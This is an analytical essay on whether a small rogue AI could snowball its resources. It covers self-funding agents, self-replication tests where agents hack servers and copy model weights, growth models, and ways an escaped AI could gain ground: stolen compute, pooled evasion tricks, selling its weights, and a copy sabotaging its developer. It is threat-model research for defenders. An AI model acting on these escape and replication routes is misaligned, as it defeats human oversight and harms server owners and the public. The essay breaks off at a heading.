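# Increasing or diminishing returns: would a small rogue AI's resources snowball or level off?

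## What a small rogue AI would need in order to grow

A rogue AI actor is one or more AI agents that run outside any human's control and gather resources for their own ends. An AI agent is a language model connected to tools that let it browse the web, write and run programs, hold accounts and spend money. A rogue actor's resources are computing power, money, access to machines and running copies of itself. Nearly all of the world's resources belong to the aligned majority, meaning people, firms, states and the AI systems under human control. A rogue actor that had just escaped its developers would hold a tiny share, perhaps one copy on one rented or stolen server. The harm it could do would depend largely on whether that share could grow.

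In 2024, METR, a group that tests AI systems for dangerous abilities, described agents that acquire resources and evade shutdown as a separate class of threat. AI companies have since given self-copying less formal weight. *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (Air, Volkov and colleagues, 2026) recounts that Anthropic's safety policy at first made autonomous replication a trigger for stricter safeguards, but that the 2026 version removed that trigger. OpenAI moved autonomous replication to a research category, so it no longer holds up a release.

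### The growth cycle and its two conditions

To grow, a rogue AI has to repeat a cycle in which it gains money or access to machines, turns that into computing power, runs more copies of itself, and sets the copies to gaining more. It can earn or steal money to rent servers, or it can break into servers and run on them without paying rent.

Qu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Sovereign Agent*, trace the cycle for an AI system that pays for and extends its own operation without human involvement. They assume that the agent keeps the goals its developer gave it, whereas a rogue AI would pursue its own, but income and expenses work the same way for both. They describe four levels of independence. At the first, a human sponsor supplies the accounts and computing, and the agent stops when the sponsor cuts it off. At the second, the agent pays its own bills but runs on the servers of a single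 hosting company, which can switch it off however much money it has. At the third, it copies itself across several hosts and can keep running if it loses any one of them. At the fourth, it also rewrites its own tools and strategies as platforms change their rules and old sources of income disappear.

Each of the two middle levels has an entry condition. To reach the second level, an agent must break even, meaning that its expected revenue over a chosen period, such as a day or a week, must at least equal its operating cost. Qu and colleagues split that cost into five terms: inference (running the model itself), outside tools, server rental and storage, transaction fees, and the waste from failed attempts. An agent reaches the third level only if new working copies appear faster than other people take copies down.

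A monthly budget for a single copy shows how the two conditions interact. Its figures are invented, except for the processor rent. Air and colleagues put the price of renting one A100, a data-centre chip big enough to run a mid-sized model, at $1 to $2 an hour.

| Item | Per month |
|---|---|
| Revenue from small online jobs | $1,800 |
| Inference (one A100 at $1.50 an hour for 720 hours) | −$1,080 |
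| Outside tools | −$120 |
| Ordinary server and storage | −$80 |
| Transaction fees | −$40 |
| Failed attempts | −$180 |
| Left over | $300 |

This copy makes a small profit, and would run at a loss if revenue fell by more than a sixth. Suppose starting another copy costs $1,500, a month's expenses in advance. The first copy then needs five months to pay for the second. Ten such copies would have $3,000 left over each month, enough to start two more. The group would still grow if hosting companies shut down one copy in ten every month, but it would shrink if they shut down three in ten, even though every surviving copy makes money. An actor running on a stolen processor would avoid the largest expense and need only $420 a month to break even, but the machine's owner would have a reason to look for it.

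### Whether an AI can pay its own way

Qu and colleagues concede that there is little evidence that AI agents can support themselves for long. They cite the Remote Labor Index, a test built from real freelance projects, on which the best agents completed 2.5% of the work to an acceptable standard. That was in 2025, and today's models are far stronger. The paper's more promising examples are small. One developer reported that an agent had published over 2,000 blog posts and earned about $200 in a week, which would not cover the processor rent in the budget above. But running costs are falling, and the maker of one model, MiniMax M2.5, says it costs about a dollar an hour to run.

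Several trials in late 2026 tested newer models with real money. In Andon Labs' *Make Me a Million-Bench*, Claude Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2 Astra and Gemini 4 Neon each opened five businesses on November 30, with $1,000 of capital per business and no human help. *AI Agents Ran 15 Real Businesses for 77 Hours* (Faisal, 2026) reported that all fifteen had lost money after 77 hours. GPT-6.2 Astra ranked first with an average loss of $89 per business, though it made no sales. Three days is a short trial, however, and many human-run businesses lose money in their first week. The rules also banned cold outreach, which a rogue AI could use anyway.

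Dropping that restraint did not help in Bottleneck Labs' *7 AI models ran real businesses* (2026). Seven models, each with $300 and an unlocked computer, had 72 hours to make as much money as they could. They sent 2,797 emails and billed strangers $12,431, mostly for work nobody had ordered, but earned no outside revenue. The agents spent $360 on purchases and used about $2,800 of inference, or roughly $130 per agent per day, although almost all of them sat idle most of the time.

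An AI has managed a café in Stockholm for a longer period. Tuutti (2026), in *Mona, the AI running a Stockholm café, still can’t turn a profit*, reported in November that the café logged fewer than ten purchases on most days, and that on many days the AI cost at least as much as the café took in.

The nearest thing to a population of self-supporting agents is iLands, a platform where people set up AI agents that look for paid work to cover their own computing. In a statement that Smith (2026) reposted in September, its founder said the average agent spent 230 of the platform's tokens a day, or about 23 cents' worth of computing. Only 173 of some 27,000 agents had run out of tokens, but this doesn't show that the rest were supporting themselves, because the company was covering much of the cost and each new agent started with enough tokens for roughly two to six weeks. The agents flooded strangers'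 inboxes with offers to work, and Koebler (2026), in *AI Agent Platform Reinvents Spam, Floods Inboxes Worldwide*, noted that many of their emails were about not making any money. A few did find buyers. Bronsdon (2026), in *I Paid an AI Agent $8 to Write About its ‘Life’*, described buying an essay at a price that would keep an average agent running for about five weeks. Curiosity of that kind can support a handful of agents, but iLands counted 77,508 by late October.

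As of early December 2026, nobody has publicly documented an AI that covered its full costs by its own work for long. Truth Terminal, a chatbot with a social media account and a cryptocurrency wallet, comes closest. The BBC called it a crypto millionaire in a 2025 headline. Qu and colleagues regard it and similar AIs as fragile because most of them depend on a single source of income, usually issuing joke cryptocurrencies, and a change in platform rules could end that income.

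Qu and colleagues answer the objection that self-support is too difficult by arguing that an agent would need to profit only in one narrow trade, or in occasional good weeks, and that cheaper computing widens the choice of trades. This limited claim seems right. The trials of 2026 mostly tested honest or merely annoying commerce over a few days, so they do not settle how much a patient agent could make from fraud or theft.

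### Whether an AI can copy itself faster than people remove it

Evidence on the second condition has changed faster. It starts with *RepliBench*, a 2025 set of tests by Black, Stickland and colleagues at the UK's AI Security Institute. They divided autonomous replication into four abilities: obtaining resources, copying a model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) out of the developer's control, setting up copies on new computers, and keeping those copies running. They wrote 20 families of tasks and tried five leading models. With ten attempts at each task, the best model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, scored above 50% on 15 of the 20 families, and on 9 of the 20 in the hardest versions. Models could rent cloud servers and get weights past simple security. They struggled to pass the identity checks that financial and hosting companies run on customers, and to set up lasting deployments.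 Black and colleagues concluded that the models of the day posed no credible threat of self-replication but were improving quickly.

RepliBench scored each skill separately. In May 2026, Air and colleagues at Palisade Research tested the steps together by asking an agent to break into a test server and leave a working copy of a model on it. Excluding runs in which a model refused, Claude Opus 4 (released in May 2025) succeeded in 6% of attempts, Opus 4.5 (November 2025) in 16%, and Opus 4.6 (February 2026) in 81%. OpenAI's models went from 0% for GPT-5 to 33% for GPT-5.4. The Claude and OpenAI models cannot access their own weights, so they installed a copy of Qwen, a Chinese model that anyone can download. Qwen models copying themselves succeeded in between 0% and 33% of attempts, depending on the version. Copies could also make further copies, and one chain passed through three new machines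 in 2 hours and 41 minutes.

The servers in these tests were much easier to attack than most real ones. Each had one simple weakness and no defences, and the agent knew where to find the weakness. Each also had the expensive processors that a large model needs, which few servers on the open internet have. Air and colleagues think that finding machines both suitable and vulnerable is probably the main obstacle outside the laboratory. In Live Science's *AI self-replication hacks 'no longer purely theoretical,' study finds*, the AI consultant Jeff Watkins went further and called it infeasible at present for a model as powerful as Anthropic's Mythos to spread this way, given the resources it needs. Other experts pointed out that moving hundreds of gigabytes across a monitored network would attract attention. Smaller models ease both problems. Scientific American's *Scientists just built a powerful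 AI computer worm* described a laboratory prototype that uses easily accessible models to spread between devices. It runs them on the machines it has infected, so the attacker doesn't have to pay for computing power.

The copies replicated faster than companies typically notice intrusions. Air and colleagues measured 30 to 60 minutes per replication, and cite a median of 10 days for a company to notice an intrusion. But nobody was trying to find and remove the copies, so the experiment didn't measure the takedown rate, which is half of the second condition. The researchers also told the model to spread, so the tests don't show that it would spread without being told to.

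*Clarifying types of rogue AI activity* (Sourbut, 2026) distinguishes four types. AI agents have already done two of them outside the laboratory, breaking into other people's systems and breaking out of the environments meant to hold them. Sourbut's running example is the attack by OpenAI agents on the model-sharing site Hugging Face in mid-2026. He considers the other two types, full escape and infiltration by an AI insider, still hypothetical but perhaps not far off. A rogue actor would need something close to full escape to go through the growth cycle, so nobody has yet been able to observe one grow or fail.

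### Why the returns matter

A rogue actor that meets both conditions grows, but the conditions don't determine how its growth changes as it gets bigger. Each gain might make the next one easier, so that growth snowballs, or harder, so that it levels off. Growth might also stay in proportion to size, or there might be a minimum size below which the actor shrinks and above which it grows rapidly.

Economists discuss such questions in terms of returns. A baker with one market stall might open a second. If the new stall is in another town and has its own customers, the baker's profit doubles, and returns are constant. If both stalls are on the same square, they share customers, so profit less than doubles and returns are diminishing. If the baker now uses enough flour to get a wholesale price, and profit more than doubles, returns are increasing. The copies in the budget above could see any of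 these results, depending on whether they find separate customers, bid against each other for the same jobs, or share what each has learned so that all earn more.

Whether returns increase or diminish affects how much time defenders have to stop a rogue actor. An actor that doubled in size every month, as it would at constant returns, would grow about a thousandfold in ten months. If mildly increasing returns made each doubling take 10% less time than the last, the same growth would take six and a half months, with the final doubling taking less than two weeks. If diminishing returns instead made each doubling take 50% longer than the last, it would take more than nine years. The first doubling takes a month in all three cases, so defenders who had seen only that month could not tell which case they faced.

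Projections of a rogue AI's growth depend heavily on the assumed supply of vulnerable machines. According to The Decoder's *AI agents can now hack computers and copy themselves*, Palisade Research built a simulator that combines the success rates and copying times from its own tests, on the assumption that vulnerable machines never run out. In the simulation, Claude Opus produces 13,000 copies in twelve hours, doubling about every 53 minutes. At that pace, there would be more copies than computers on Earth within two days, so growth has to slow at some point. If it slows after a few dozen copies because suitable servers are scarce, a company that notices the intrusion on the tenth day can still clean up, but if it slows only after tens of thousands, defenders will have lost their chance to contain the outbreak on the first day.

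## How returns to size decide who gains share

Whether a rogue actor gains share depends on how fast its resources grow compared with those of the aligned majority. A rogue whose resources doubled every month would still lose share if everyone else's doubled every fortnight. If both sides follow the same growth law, increasing returns favour the majority because it is larger, while diminishing returns let the small rogue catch up.

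### The growth equation

Suppose an actor reinvests everything it earns. Its resources R then grow at a speed equal to its income, which a simple model writes as

dR/dt = aR^φ

The number a is the actor's productivity, or its income per period when R is 1. The growth exponent φ determines the returns to size, because doubling R multiplies income by 2^φ. That factor is 1.4 when φ is 0.5 (diminishing returns), 2 when φ is 1 (constant returns) and 2.8 when φ is 1.5 (increasing returns).

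Several fields use this equation. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, applies it to AI systems that help to build better AI systems, with a measure of capability in place of resources. He also cites the economist Michael Kremer, who found that over the last million years the human population's growth rate was roughly proportional to its size, which puts φ near 2. *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026), which models how AI developers turn computing power into research, assumes an exponent of one half, so four times as much computing only doubles the pace of research.

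A single exponent can combine several opposing effects. In one model of AI research that Ord discusses, the exponent φ equals 1 + λ − β. λ is 1 if twice as many researchers get twice as much done, and less if they duplicate each other's work. β measures how quickly new ideas get harder to find. If λ is 0.6 and β is 0.4, φ is 1.2, and if the two values are swapped, φ is 0.8. Similarly, a rogue AI whose copies teach each other useful tricks could still face diminishing returns if the easy targets ran out fast enough.

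Dividing the equation by R gives the percentage growth rate, aR^(φ−1). It falls with size if φ is below 1 and rises with size if φ is above 1. Starting from a size R₀, resources follow one of three paths:

- When φ is below 1, R = (R₀^(1−φ) + (1−φ)at)^(1/(1−φ)). Resources keep growing, but by a smaller percentage each period.
- When φ is 1, R = R₀e^(at). This is exponential growth, by the same percentage each period.
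- When φ is above 1, the first formula still holds, but the outer bracket shrinks over time and reaches zero at t = R₀^(1−φ)/((φ−1)a). This is hyperbolic growth. R becomes infinite at that moment, which comes sooner for an actor that starts out larger.

### A rogue at 1 and a majority at 10,000

In this example, both sides have a productivity of 1, the rogue starts with 1 unit of resources and the majority with 10,000, and neither interferes with the other's growth.

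When φ is 0.5, the rogue at first grows at 100% per period and the majority at 1%. The square root of each side's resources rises by one half per period, starting at 1 for the rogue and 100 for the majority. By t = 20, the rogue has 121 and the majority 12,100, so the ratio of the majority's resources to the rogue's has fallen from 10,000:1 to 100:1. By t = 200, they have 10,201 and 40,000, or about 4:1, and the rogue's share of the total has risen from 0.01% to 20%. The majority still gains more in absolute terms, so its lead grows from 9,999 to 29,799 and the rogue never overtakes it.

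When φ is 1, both sides grow at 100% per period, compounded continuously. After ten periods each is about 22,000 times its original size, and the ratio between them is still 10,000 to 1.

When φ is 1.5, the majority starts out growing at 10,000% per period and the rogue at 100%. The majority's resources reach 40,000 at t = 0.01 and a million at t = 0.018, and the formula gives infinity at t = 0.02. By then the rogue's resources have grown by 2%, and they would not become infinite until t = 2.

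No real quantity of money or computing power becomes infinite, and Ord expects such models to fail before they reach infinity. One reason is that each turn of a growth cycle takes time. He proves that growth cannot reach infinity in a finite time unless the length of a turn shrinks towards zero. But the majority's advantage doesn't depend on growth reaching infinity. If each side can reinvest only once every 0.02 periods, then after two rounds the majority has about 134,000, more than 13 times its starting amount, while the rogue has grown by 4%.

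The rogue AI and the majority are at different points on the same curve. If growth gets easier with size, the majority already benefits from this far more than the rogue does. If growth gets harder with size, the majority has used up its best opportunities, while the rogue still has its own ahead of it. Increasing returns alone therefore don't show that a rogue AI would snowball into dominance. There must also be a reason why the rogue would get better returns than the majority, or why the majority would fail to get the returns available to it.

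### How much better the rogue would have to be

Higher productivity could be that reason. The rogue gains share if its productivity a is more than (M/r)^(φ−1) times the majority's, where M/r is the majority's size divided by the rogue's. The last two columns of the table give this threshold, at which both sides would grow at the same percentage rate.

| φ | Doubling resources multiplies income by | Majority 10,000 times larger | Majority a billion times larger |
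|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.41 | 1/100 | 1/32,000 |
| 0.9 | 1.87 | 1/2.5 | 1/7.9 |
| 1 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| 1.1 | 2.14 | 2.5 | 7.9 |
| 1.5 | 2.83 | 100 | 32,000 |
| 2 | 4 | 10,000 | 1 billion |

If φ = 1.5 and the majority has 10,000 times the rogue's resources, the rogue must be more than 100 times as productive as the majority to gain share. If φ = 0.5 and the resource gap is the same, the rogue could be one-hundredth as productive and still keep its share.

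A rogue AI might have a moderate advantage because it saves more. If the majority consumed four-fifths of its income while the rogue reinvested all of its own, the majority's a would in effect fall to a fifth of its value, giving the rogue a five-fold advantage. Theft could add to that. In the monthly budget for a single copy, running on a stolen processor would raise the money left over from $300 to $1,380, a factor of 4.6. Multiplied together, the two advantages come to 23, still well short of 100.

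If returns increase only slightly, such advantages could be enough to outweigh the majority's size. If the majority is 10,000 times larger, a five-fold advantage is enough as long as φ is below about 1.17. If the majority is a billion times larger, which is closer to the position of one server against the world, φ has to be below about 1.08.

### The same result among self-copying molecules

The biologists Eörs Szathmáry and John Maynard Smith had already used the same equation to describe the growth of self-copying molecules, the likely forerunners of life. An exponent below 1 leads to "survival of everybody", an exponent of 1 to survival of the fittest, and an exponent above 1 to "survival of the common" (recounted in Karev and Koonin, 2013, *Parabolic replicator dynamics and the principle of minimum Tsallis information gain*).

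Survival of everybody results from the way some short strands of genetic material copy themselves. Each strand serves as a template on which a new one forms. The new strand sticks to its template, and neither can serve as a template again until they separate. Single strands of the same type also pair up when they meet, which happens more often as they become common. Growth is therefore roughly proportional to the square root of the number of strands. *Adaptive Dynamics of Parabolic Replicators* (Meszéna and Szathmáry, 2001) credits Günter von Kiedrowski with first observing such growth in 1986, and Szathmáry and Irina Gladkih with working out in 1989 that it lets fast and slow copiers coexist. They coexist because each type's growth per strand slows as the type becomes common and speeds up as it becomes rare, so a rare type can recover.

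Karev and Koonin also derive that, at an exponent of one half, each type's long-run share is proportional to the square of its copying rate, regardless of its starting numbers. A rogue AI half as productive as the majority would then end up with a fifth of the combined total, and one twice as productive would end up with four-fifths.

At an exponent of 1, the fastest-growing type eventually takes over, and the size of its advantage affects only how long that takes. An actor that grew one percentage point faster per period than a rival 10,000 times its size would need about 920 periods to catch up, or about 92 with a ten-point advantage.

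Exponents above 1 arise when molecules have to cooperate. *Nonequilibrium Entropic Bounds for Darwinian Replicators* (Piñero and Solé, 2018) describes a reaction in which two molecules together make a third, so growth is proportional to the square of their number. The time until their number explodes is inversely proportional to the starting number, so a type that starts with 10,000 times as many molecules explodes 10,000 times sooner. This case has the least evidence. According to *On the exclusion of exponential autocatalysts by sub-exponential autocatalysts* (Sakref and Rivoire, 2023), no experiment had yet demonstrated such growth in self-copying molecules.

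The common type may also lose its lead later. In the model in *Evolutionary Game-Theoretic Approach to the Population Dynamics of Early Replicators*, starting shares decide the contest between two hyperbolic types, but a rare exponential type can invade if it copies itself fast enough, because its growth rate per copy doesn't depend on how many copies there are.

An exponent below 1 does not always protect the weaker type. In *Stochastic parabolic growth promotes coexistence and a relaxed error threshold*, Paczkó, Szathmáry and Szilágyi (2024) simulated populations of 1,000 to 100,000 molecules. The types coexisted most reliably when the population was large and they copied themselves at similar speeds. When the researchers cut the supply of building blocks, the fittest types drove out the rest.

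### Where the simple result breaks down

The catch-up at φ = 0.5 assumes that only an actor's own size slows its growth. Meszéna and Szathmáry show that the rare type loses its advantage if the combined size of both types slows each of them equally. In the worked example, both sides would then grow at about 1% per period, and the ratio would stay at 10,000 to 1. The same happens to bakers who share one square, because the total number of stalls slows every baker equally, even one with few stalls.

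Kovács, Barabás and colleagues (2026) argue in *The ecology and evolution of sub-exponential replicators* that a recent theory, in which diminishing returns allow many species to share an ecosystem, still requires ecologists to show that each species slows its own growth more than it slows the others'. Whether real species grow with diminishing returns is also disputed. Whether a rogue AI would slow its own growth more than its competitors' probably depends on how it gets resources. If it does freelance work, it competes with millions of people and legitimate AI agents for the same jobs. If it breaks into servers, it competes with other criminals but not with law-abiding firms.

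The majority also consists of multiple actors. If it were 10,000 separate actors of size 1, each would grow as fast as the rogue whatever the value of φ, and the rogue would neither catch up nor fall behind. If it were 100 actors of size 100, each would grow ten times as fast as the rogue at φ = 1.5 and a tenth as fast at φ = 0.5, whereas a single actor of size 10,000 would grow 100 times as fast and a hundredth as fast, respectively. The relevant size is that of the group whose members share the gains. The same issue arises in Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?*, where accelerating growth keeps widening a country's lead only if the country or trading bloc grows as a unit and others don't catch up by copying its technology.

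The rogue and the majority may also follow different growth laws. If the rogue had φ = 1.5 and the majority had φ = 1, both with a productivity of 1, the rogue would overtake just before t = 2. A snowballing argument requires this situation. If only the rogue had diminishing returns, it would gain share only temporarily. For example, if the majority grew at a steady 3% per period and the rogue had φ = 0.5, the rogue's share would rise from 0.01% to about 1.6% at t = 65, then decline as its growth rate fell below 3%.

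In a chemical version of this, Kovács and colleagues found that when a population contains one exponential type, that type absorbs any increase in the total number of molecules the environment can hold, while the numbers of the sub-exponential types stay the same. But in Sakref and Rivoire's model, a sufficiently productive sub-exponential type can drive out an exponential one when raw materials are scarce.

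The exponent can also change as an actor grows. The φ = 0.5 formula gives a rogue of size 0.0001 a growth rate of 10,000% per period, and the rate rises without limit as size approaches zero, so under this equation no sub-exponential type can die out. Kovács and colleagues modelled the pairing of strands directly and found that each type has a maximum growth rate, which it reaches when it is rare. A type cannot get established if its maximum is below the rate at which the rest of the population replaces itself. A rogue AI's growth rate also has a maximum, because each new copy takes time to set up.

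The growth pattern can also change at larger sizes. In Crawley and Tanaka's model (*Ecology of AI Agents*, 2026), the percentage growth rate of a population of cooperating AI agents rises with its size and then levels off at a constant, so φ starts above 1 and falls towards 1. Logistic growth begins with an exponent close to 1 and stops at a ceiling. Ord expects an AI system that improves itself to go through several such phases, and he warns that returns measured over a limited range cannot show whether growth will eventually explode. A test with a few dozen agents has the same weakness, because it measures the exponent only at that size.

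The equation also leaves out losses. A loss that takes the same percentage from both sides doesn't affect the ratio between them, but defenders would try to shut down only the rogue. If takedowns removed 5% of its resources each period, the rogue in the φ = 0.5 example would stop growing at 400, while the majority went on growing. The rogue would still survive. *Towards open-ended evolution in self-replicating molecular systems* explains that competition for shared building blocks eliminates the weakest type only if the exponent on growth is at least as large as the exponent on loss. Here the growth exponent is 0.5, and the loss exponent is 1 because takedowns remove a fixed percentage.

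The value of φ depends on what R measures. Ord's example is chess programs, which have gained a roughly constant number of Elo points a year. Elo is a logarithm of playing strength, so the same progress is exponential on the underlying scale. Money and processors are easier to count than skill, but a rogue AI also needs working accounts and places to run undetected, and each of these resources may have its own exponent. If its income grew in proportion to its size while safe hosts became scarcer, the number of running copies would show diminishing returns however much money it had.

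## The case that a small rogue AI would snowball

A rogue AI would snowball past the aligned majority only if it benefited more from increasing returns than the majority did. Economists have described several ways that success makes further success easier. Early leads attract followers, networks become more useful as they grow, practice lowers costs, and in some markets the winner earns nearly everything. Each has a plausible counterpart among copies of an AI. But the economists were writing about typewriters, aircraft and singers, so applying their work to rogue AI is an inference.

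### How a small lead becomes a large one

In the nineteenth century, Alfred Marshall saw that if competing firms' costs all fall as they grow, one firm will take the market, but he could not work out which. In *On Competing Technologies and Historical Small Events* (1983), the economist W. Brian Arthur found a way to calculate the odds. He imagined two new technologies, A and B, competing to replace an outdated one. Half the buyers prefer A and half prefer B, and they arrive in random order. Each technology improves as more people adopt it, so buyers consider both their own preference and how many people have already adopted each one.

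Suppose a buyer's preferred technology is worth 10 extra points to them, and each earlier adopter of a technology adds 2 points to its value. A buyer who prefers B will still choose A once A is six adopters ahead. From then on everyone chooses A, even if B would have become the better technology with the same amount of use. With these numbers, it takes 36 buyers on average for one technology to lock in the market.

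Journals rejected the paper for years before one published it in 1989. In *Preface to Increasing Returns and Path Dependence in the Economy*, Arthur (1994) recalls that in 1987 one economist told him increasing returns didn't exist, and a second added that if they did, economists couldn't allow them.

With the mathematicians Yuri Ermoliev and Yuri Kaniovski, Arthur also developed a more general model, based on an urn of coloured balls. The simplest urn of this kind, named after George Pólya, starts with one red ball and one blue ball. Someone draws a ball at random, puts it back and adds another of the same colour. A short run might go like this:

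| Draw | Chance of blue | Colour drawn | Urn afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1/2 | Blue | 2 blue, 1 red |
| 2 | 2/3 | Blue | 3 blue, 1 red |
| 3 | 3/4 | Red | 3 blue, 2 red |
| 4 | 3/5 | Blue | 4 blue, 2 red |
| 5 | 2/3 | Blue | 5 blue, 2 red |

Early draws matter most, because one extra ball changes the proportions far more when the urn is nearly empty. The share of blue balls eventually settles, but Hand explains in *History Matters* that every final share is equally likely. Pólya's urn therefore usually leaves both colours with part of the market.

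Arthur and his colleagues wanted to allow for stronger feedback, in which a product's chance of winning the next customer can rise faster than its share. Franchini (2025), in *The Urn of Hill, Lane and Sudderth*, describes a version with two products, in which each new customer asks at least three earlier customers what they bought and copies the majority. If each new customer asks three, a product with 60% of past sales wins about 65% of new ones, and one with 90% wins about 97%. One product almost surely ends up with a monopoly.

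The counterpart for a rogue AI would be a lucky break in its first days, such as a stolen cryptocurrency wallet or a powerful server that nobody checks. Either would let it run more copies, which would find the next break sooner.

### Copies that pool their discoveries

Arthur's buyers care how many other people made the same choice. *Network Externalities, Competition, and Compatibility* (Katz and Shapiro, 1985) gives several reasons why they might. A telephone is more useful when more people have one, a popular computer attracts more software, and a popular make of car is easier to get repaired. In the paper's model, a buyer will pay r + v(y) for a product, where r is the buyer's own liking for it and v(y) is the value of belonging to a network that the buyer expects to have y users.

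Buyers' expectations matter because they have to choose before they know how large each network will be. If they expect one firm to dominate, they will pay more for its product, and it will dominate. With the same tastes and costs, the market can end up with several equal sellers or only one, depending on what buyers expect.

Copies of a rogue AI could form a network without any customers. Suppose each copy discovers one useful trick a month, such as a hosting company that doesn't check its customers' identities, and each trick is worth $10 a month to every copy that knows it. Ten copies that share their tricks gain $100 each, or $1,000 in total. A hundred copies gain $1,000 each, or $100,000. Ten times as many copies gain a hundred times as much, which corresponds to a growth exponent φ of 2.

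This calculation assumes that no two copies find the same trick. Copies of one model tend to think alike, so many of their discoveries would probably be duplicates. If the hundred copies found only ten different tricks, each copy would gain $100, the same as in the group of ten, so returns would be constant.

### Skills learned once and copied to all

In 1936, the aeronautical engineer Theodore Wright reported that the labour needed to build an aircraft fell by about 20% each time the total number built doubled. The usual formula for such a learning curve is

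cost of the xth unit = c₁x^(−b)

where c₁ is the cost of the first unit and b measures how fast people learn. If cost falls by 20% per doubling, 2^(−b) = 0.8, so b is about 0.32. When the first unit costs $100, the second costs $80, the fourth $64, the eighth $51 and the thousandth about $11.

In 1962, Kenneth Arrow included this learning-by-doing in a theory of economic growth. In his theory, workers and engineers learn from each round of investment, and their knowledge spreads to other firms, so the firm that invests doesn't keep the whole benefit.

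A rogue AI could keep more of what it learns than a human firm can. A firm has to train each new worker, but an AI can write down what it has learned for all its copies to read, or retrain one copy and duplicate it. Suppose a hundred copies have each done a task ten times. Sharing everything they learned would move each copy from the tenth unit on the learning curve, where the task costs $48, to the thousandth, where it costs $11.

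This kind of learning can make returns increase. If an actor's resources and experience both double, each task costs 20% less, so the actor can do 2.5 times as many. As long as the pay per task doesn't fall, φ is 1 + b, or about 1.32.

The majority also learns from practice, and has had much more of it. On the curve above, a beginner's costs are 19 times those of an actor that has done the task 10,000 times. The beginner improves faster, halving its costs by the ninth task, while the veteran needs about 76,000 more tasks to halve its own. A rogue AI would therefore gain most from practising tasks the majority has little experience with, such as keeping an AI hidden from people who are trying to shut it down. In ordinary programming or online selling, practice would add little to what it had already learned in training.

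The rogue AI also avoids a large expense, because its developer has already paid for that training. Arthur (1996), in *Increasing Returns and the New World of Business*, lists high up-front costs as a major source of increasing returns in technology. The first disk of Windows cost Microsoft $50 million, and later ones cost $3 each. The average cost is $53 at a million disks and $8 at ten million, so a software company normally has to sell many copies before that average is low. The rogue AI doesn't need that scale, because even its first copy requires only the computing power to run it.

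This helps a rogue AI start small, but it does not by itself make growth accelerate. Average cost falls with size only when there is a fixed cost to spread over more units. If the rogue AI has paid no fixed cost, its hundredth copy costs as much to run as its first. It would get increasing returns if it paid fixed costs itself, for instance to develop a hacking tool that every copy could use or to train a better successor.

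### Contests in which a slight edge takes the prize

Sherwin Rosen explained in 1981 why a few performers earn far more than others who are nearly as good. Listeners do not regard several mediocre singers as a substitute for one great singer, and recordings let the great singer reach millions of people with little more effort than it takes to reach hundreds.

Robert Frank and Philip Cook extended the idea in their 1995 book *The Winner-Take-All Society*. They argued that markets where pay depends on rank had spread from sport and entertainment to fields such as law, publishing and finance. They also warned that large prizes attract too many contestants, most of whom waste their effort.

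Contests in which the prize depends on rank rather than size suit a small actor, so a rogue AI could look for ones where it had a slight edge. Suppose the prices of a currency on two exchanges drift apart a hundred times a day, and each gap is worth $1,000 to whoever trades on it first. A trader who is always a thousandth of a second faster than the rest makes $100,000 a day, and the others make nothing. Similarly, the first intruder to exploit a flaw in a server can repair it and keep other intruders out.

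But the rogue has to be the best in the contest, and an escaped model is unlikely to stay the best for long. Its developers and their rivals keep releasing better models, and the aligned majority of AIs can enter any legal contest with far more computing power. Serving customers also differs from selling recordings because each extra customer uses processor time, so even the most talented AI could not serve millions of people from one stolen server.

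Winning one prize also wouldn't make an AI's resources snowball unless it improved the odds of winning again. A trading AI could spend its profits on a faster connection, but once it was the fastest, further spending would bring in little.

### The know-how in an escaped AI's weights

A rogue AI may be in a stronger position than its money and servers suggest. In *Rogue AGI Embodies Valuable Intellectual Property*, Xu and Shulman (2021) consider a company, Alpha, that spends a trillion dollars training Alice, an artificial general intelligence (an AI that can do most of what people can do). Alice copies itself onto the internet. It might then grow faster than Alpha because it no longer bears the "alignment tax", the extra cost of keeping an AI safe and obedient. But Alpha starts with 100 to a million times Alice's resources, and Xu and Shulman doubt that faster growth alone would close the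 gap.

They compare Alice to an employee who leaves a trillion-dollar hedge fund with $100 million, or 0.01% of its money. They estimate that if the employee's money grew at twice the fund's yearly rate, catching up would take 13 years. But the employee also knows the fund's secret trading strategies, which account for much of its value. With that knowledge included, the employee may have left with closer to 10% of the fund's wealth than 0.01%. The employee could also sell the strategies to a rival.

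Alice could likewise sell its weights to Beta, a company that wants to compete with Alpha. Xu and Shulman assume that a monopoly on Alice-like models is worth one to three times the cost of training, that competition halves the profits, and that Beta expects to win 10% to 50% of the market. They conclude that the weights are worth between $50 billion and $1.5 trillion to Beta, although multiplying their figures gives an upper limit of $750 billion.

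If investors saw such AI coming, its value could be a noticeable share of the world's wealth, and they would bid up the price of researchers and computers until training cost a substantial fraction of what the finished model was worth. Xu and Shulman think a developer might triple its money under those conditions, but not multiply it by thirty.

If the argument is right, a rogue AI would need a much smaller productivity advantage. At φ = 1.5, increasing its resources from a ten-thousandth of the majority's to a tenth cuts the advantage it needs from 100-fold to 3.2-fold. The argument implies that the rogue would start with more resources, but it does not show that its returns would increase from there.

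A reader of the essay, writing as Hoagy, pointed out that 13 years is correct only if the employee's wealth doubles relative to the fund's every year. If the fund grew by 5% a year and the employee's wealth by 10%, catching up would take 189 years by Hoagy's estimate (an exact calculation gives 198). Hoagy added that investors can move their money much faster than that, so an employee who attracted other people's capital might not need decades.

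Ben Pace questioned the price of the weights. When a second seller enters a market, the two can undercut each other until they barely cover their costs, so profits may fall by much more than half. Xu replied that he was unsure how this works out in practice and had not found data on it.

Donald Hobson objected to counting resources at all, arguing that a large stock of them doesn't guarantee safety from a small opponent, because an AI can steal money or deceive the people who control that money. Daniel Kokotajlo agreed, and cited Cortés, Pizarro and Afonso de Albuquerque as cases where a few people conquered many. He also noted that the copy of Alice still inside Alpha might refuse to work or quietly undermine the company. These objections imply that the essay understates the danger. The conquistadors are uncertain evidence, though, since they relied heavily on local allies, and a rogue AI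 would need to find allies too.

The sale looks like the weakest step. The weights are valuable only while few others have them, and Beta could resell them. Beta could also keep them without paying, since an escaped AI can't take a customer to court. Freely downloadable models, such as the Qwen versions that copied themselves in Palisade Research's tests, would have nothing to sell. The know-how would still help such a model do its own work, but everyone else would have it too.

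### Overtaking an incumbent

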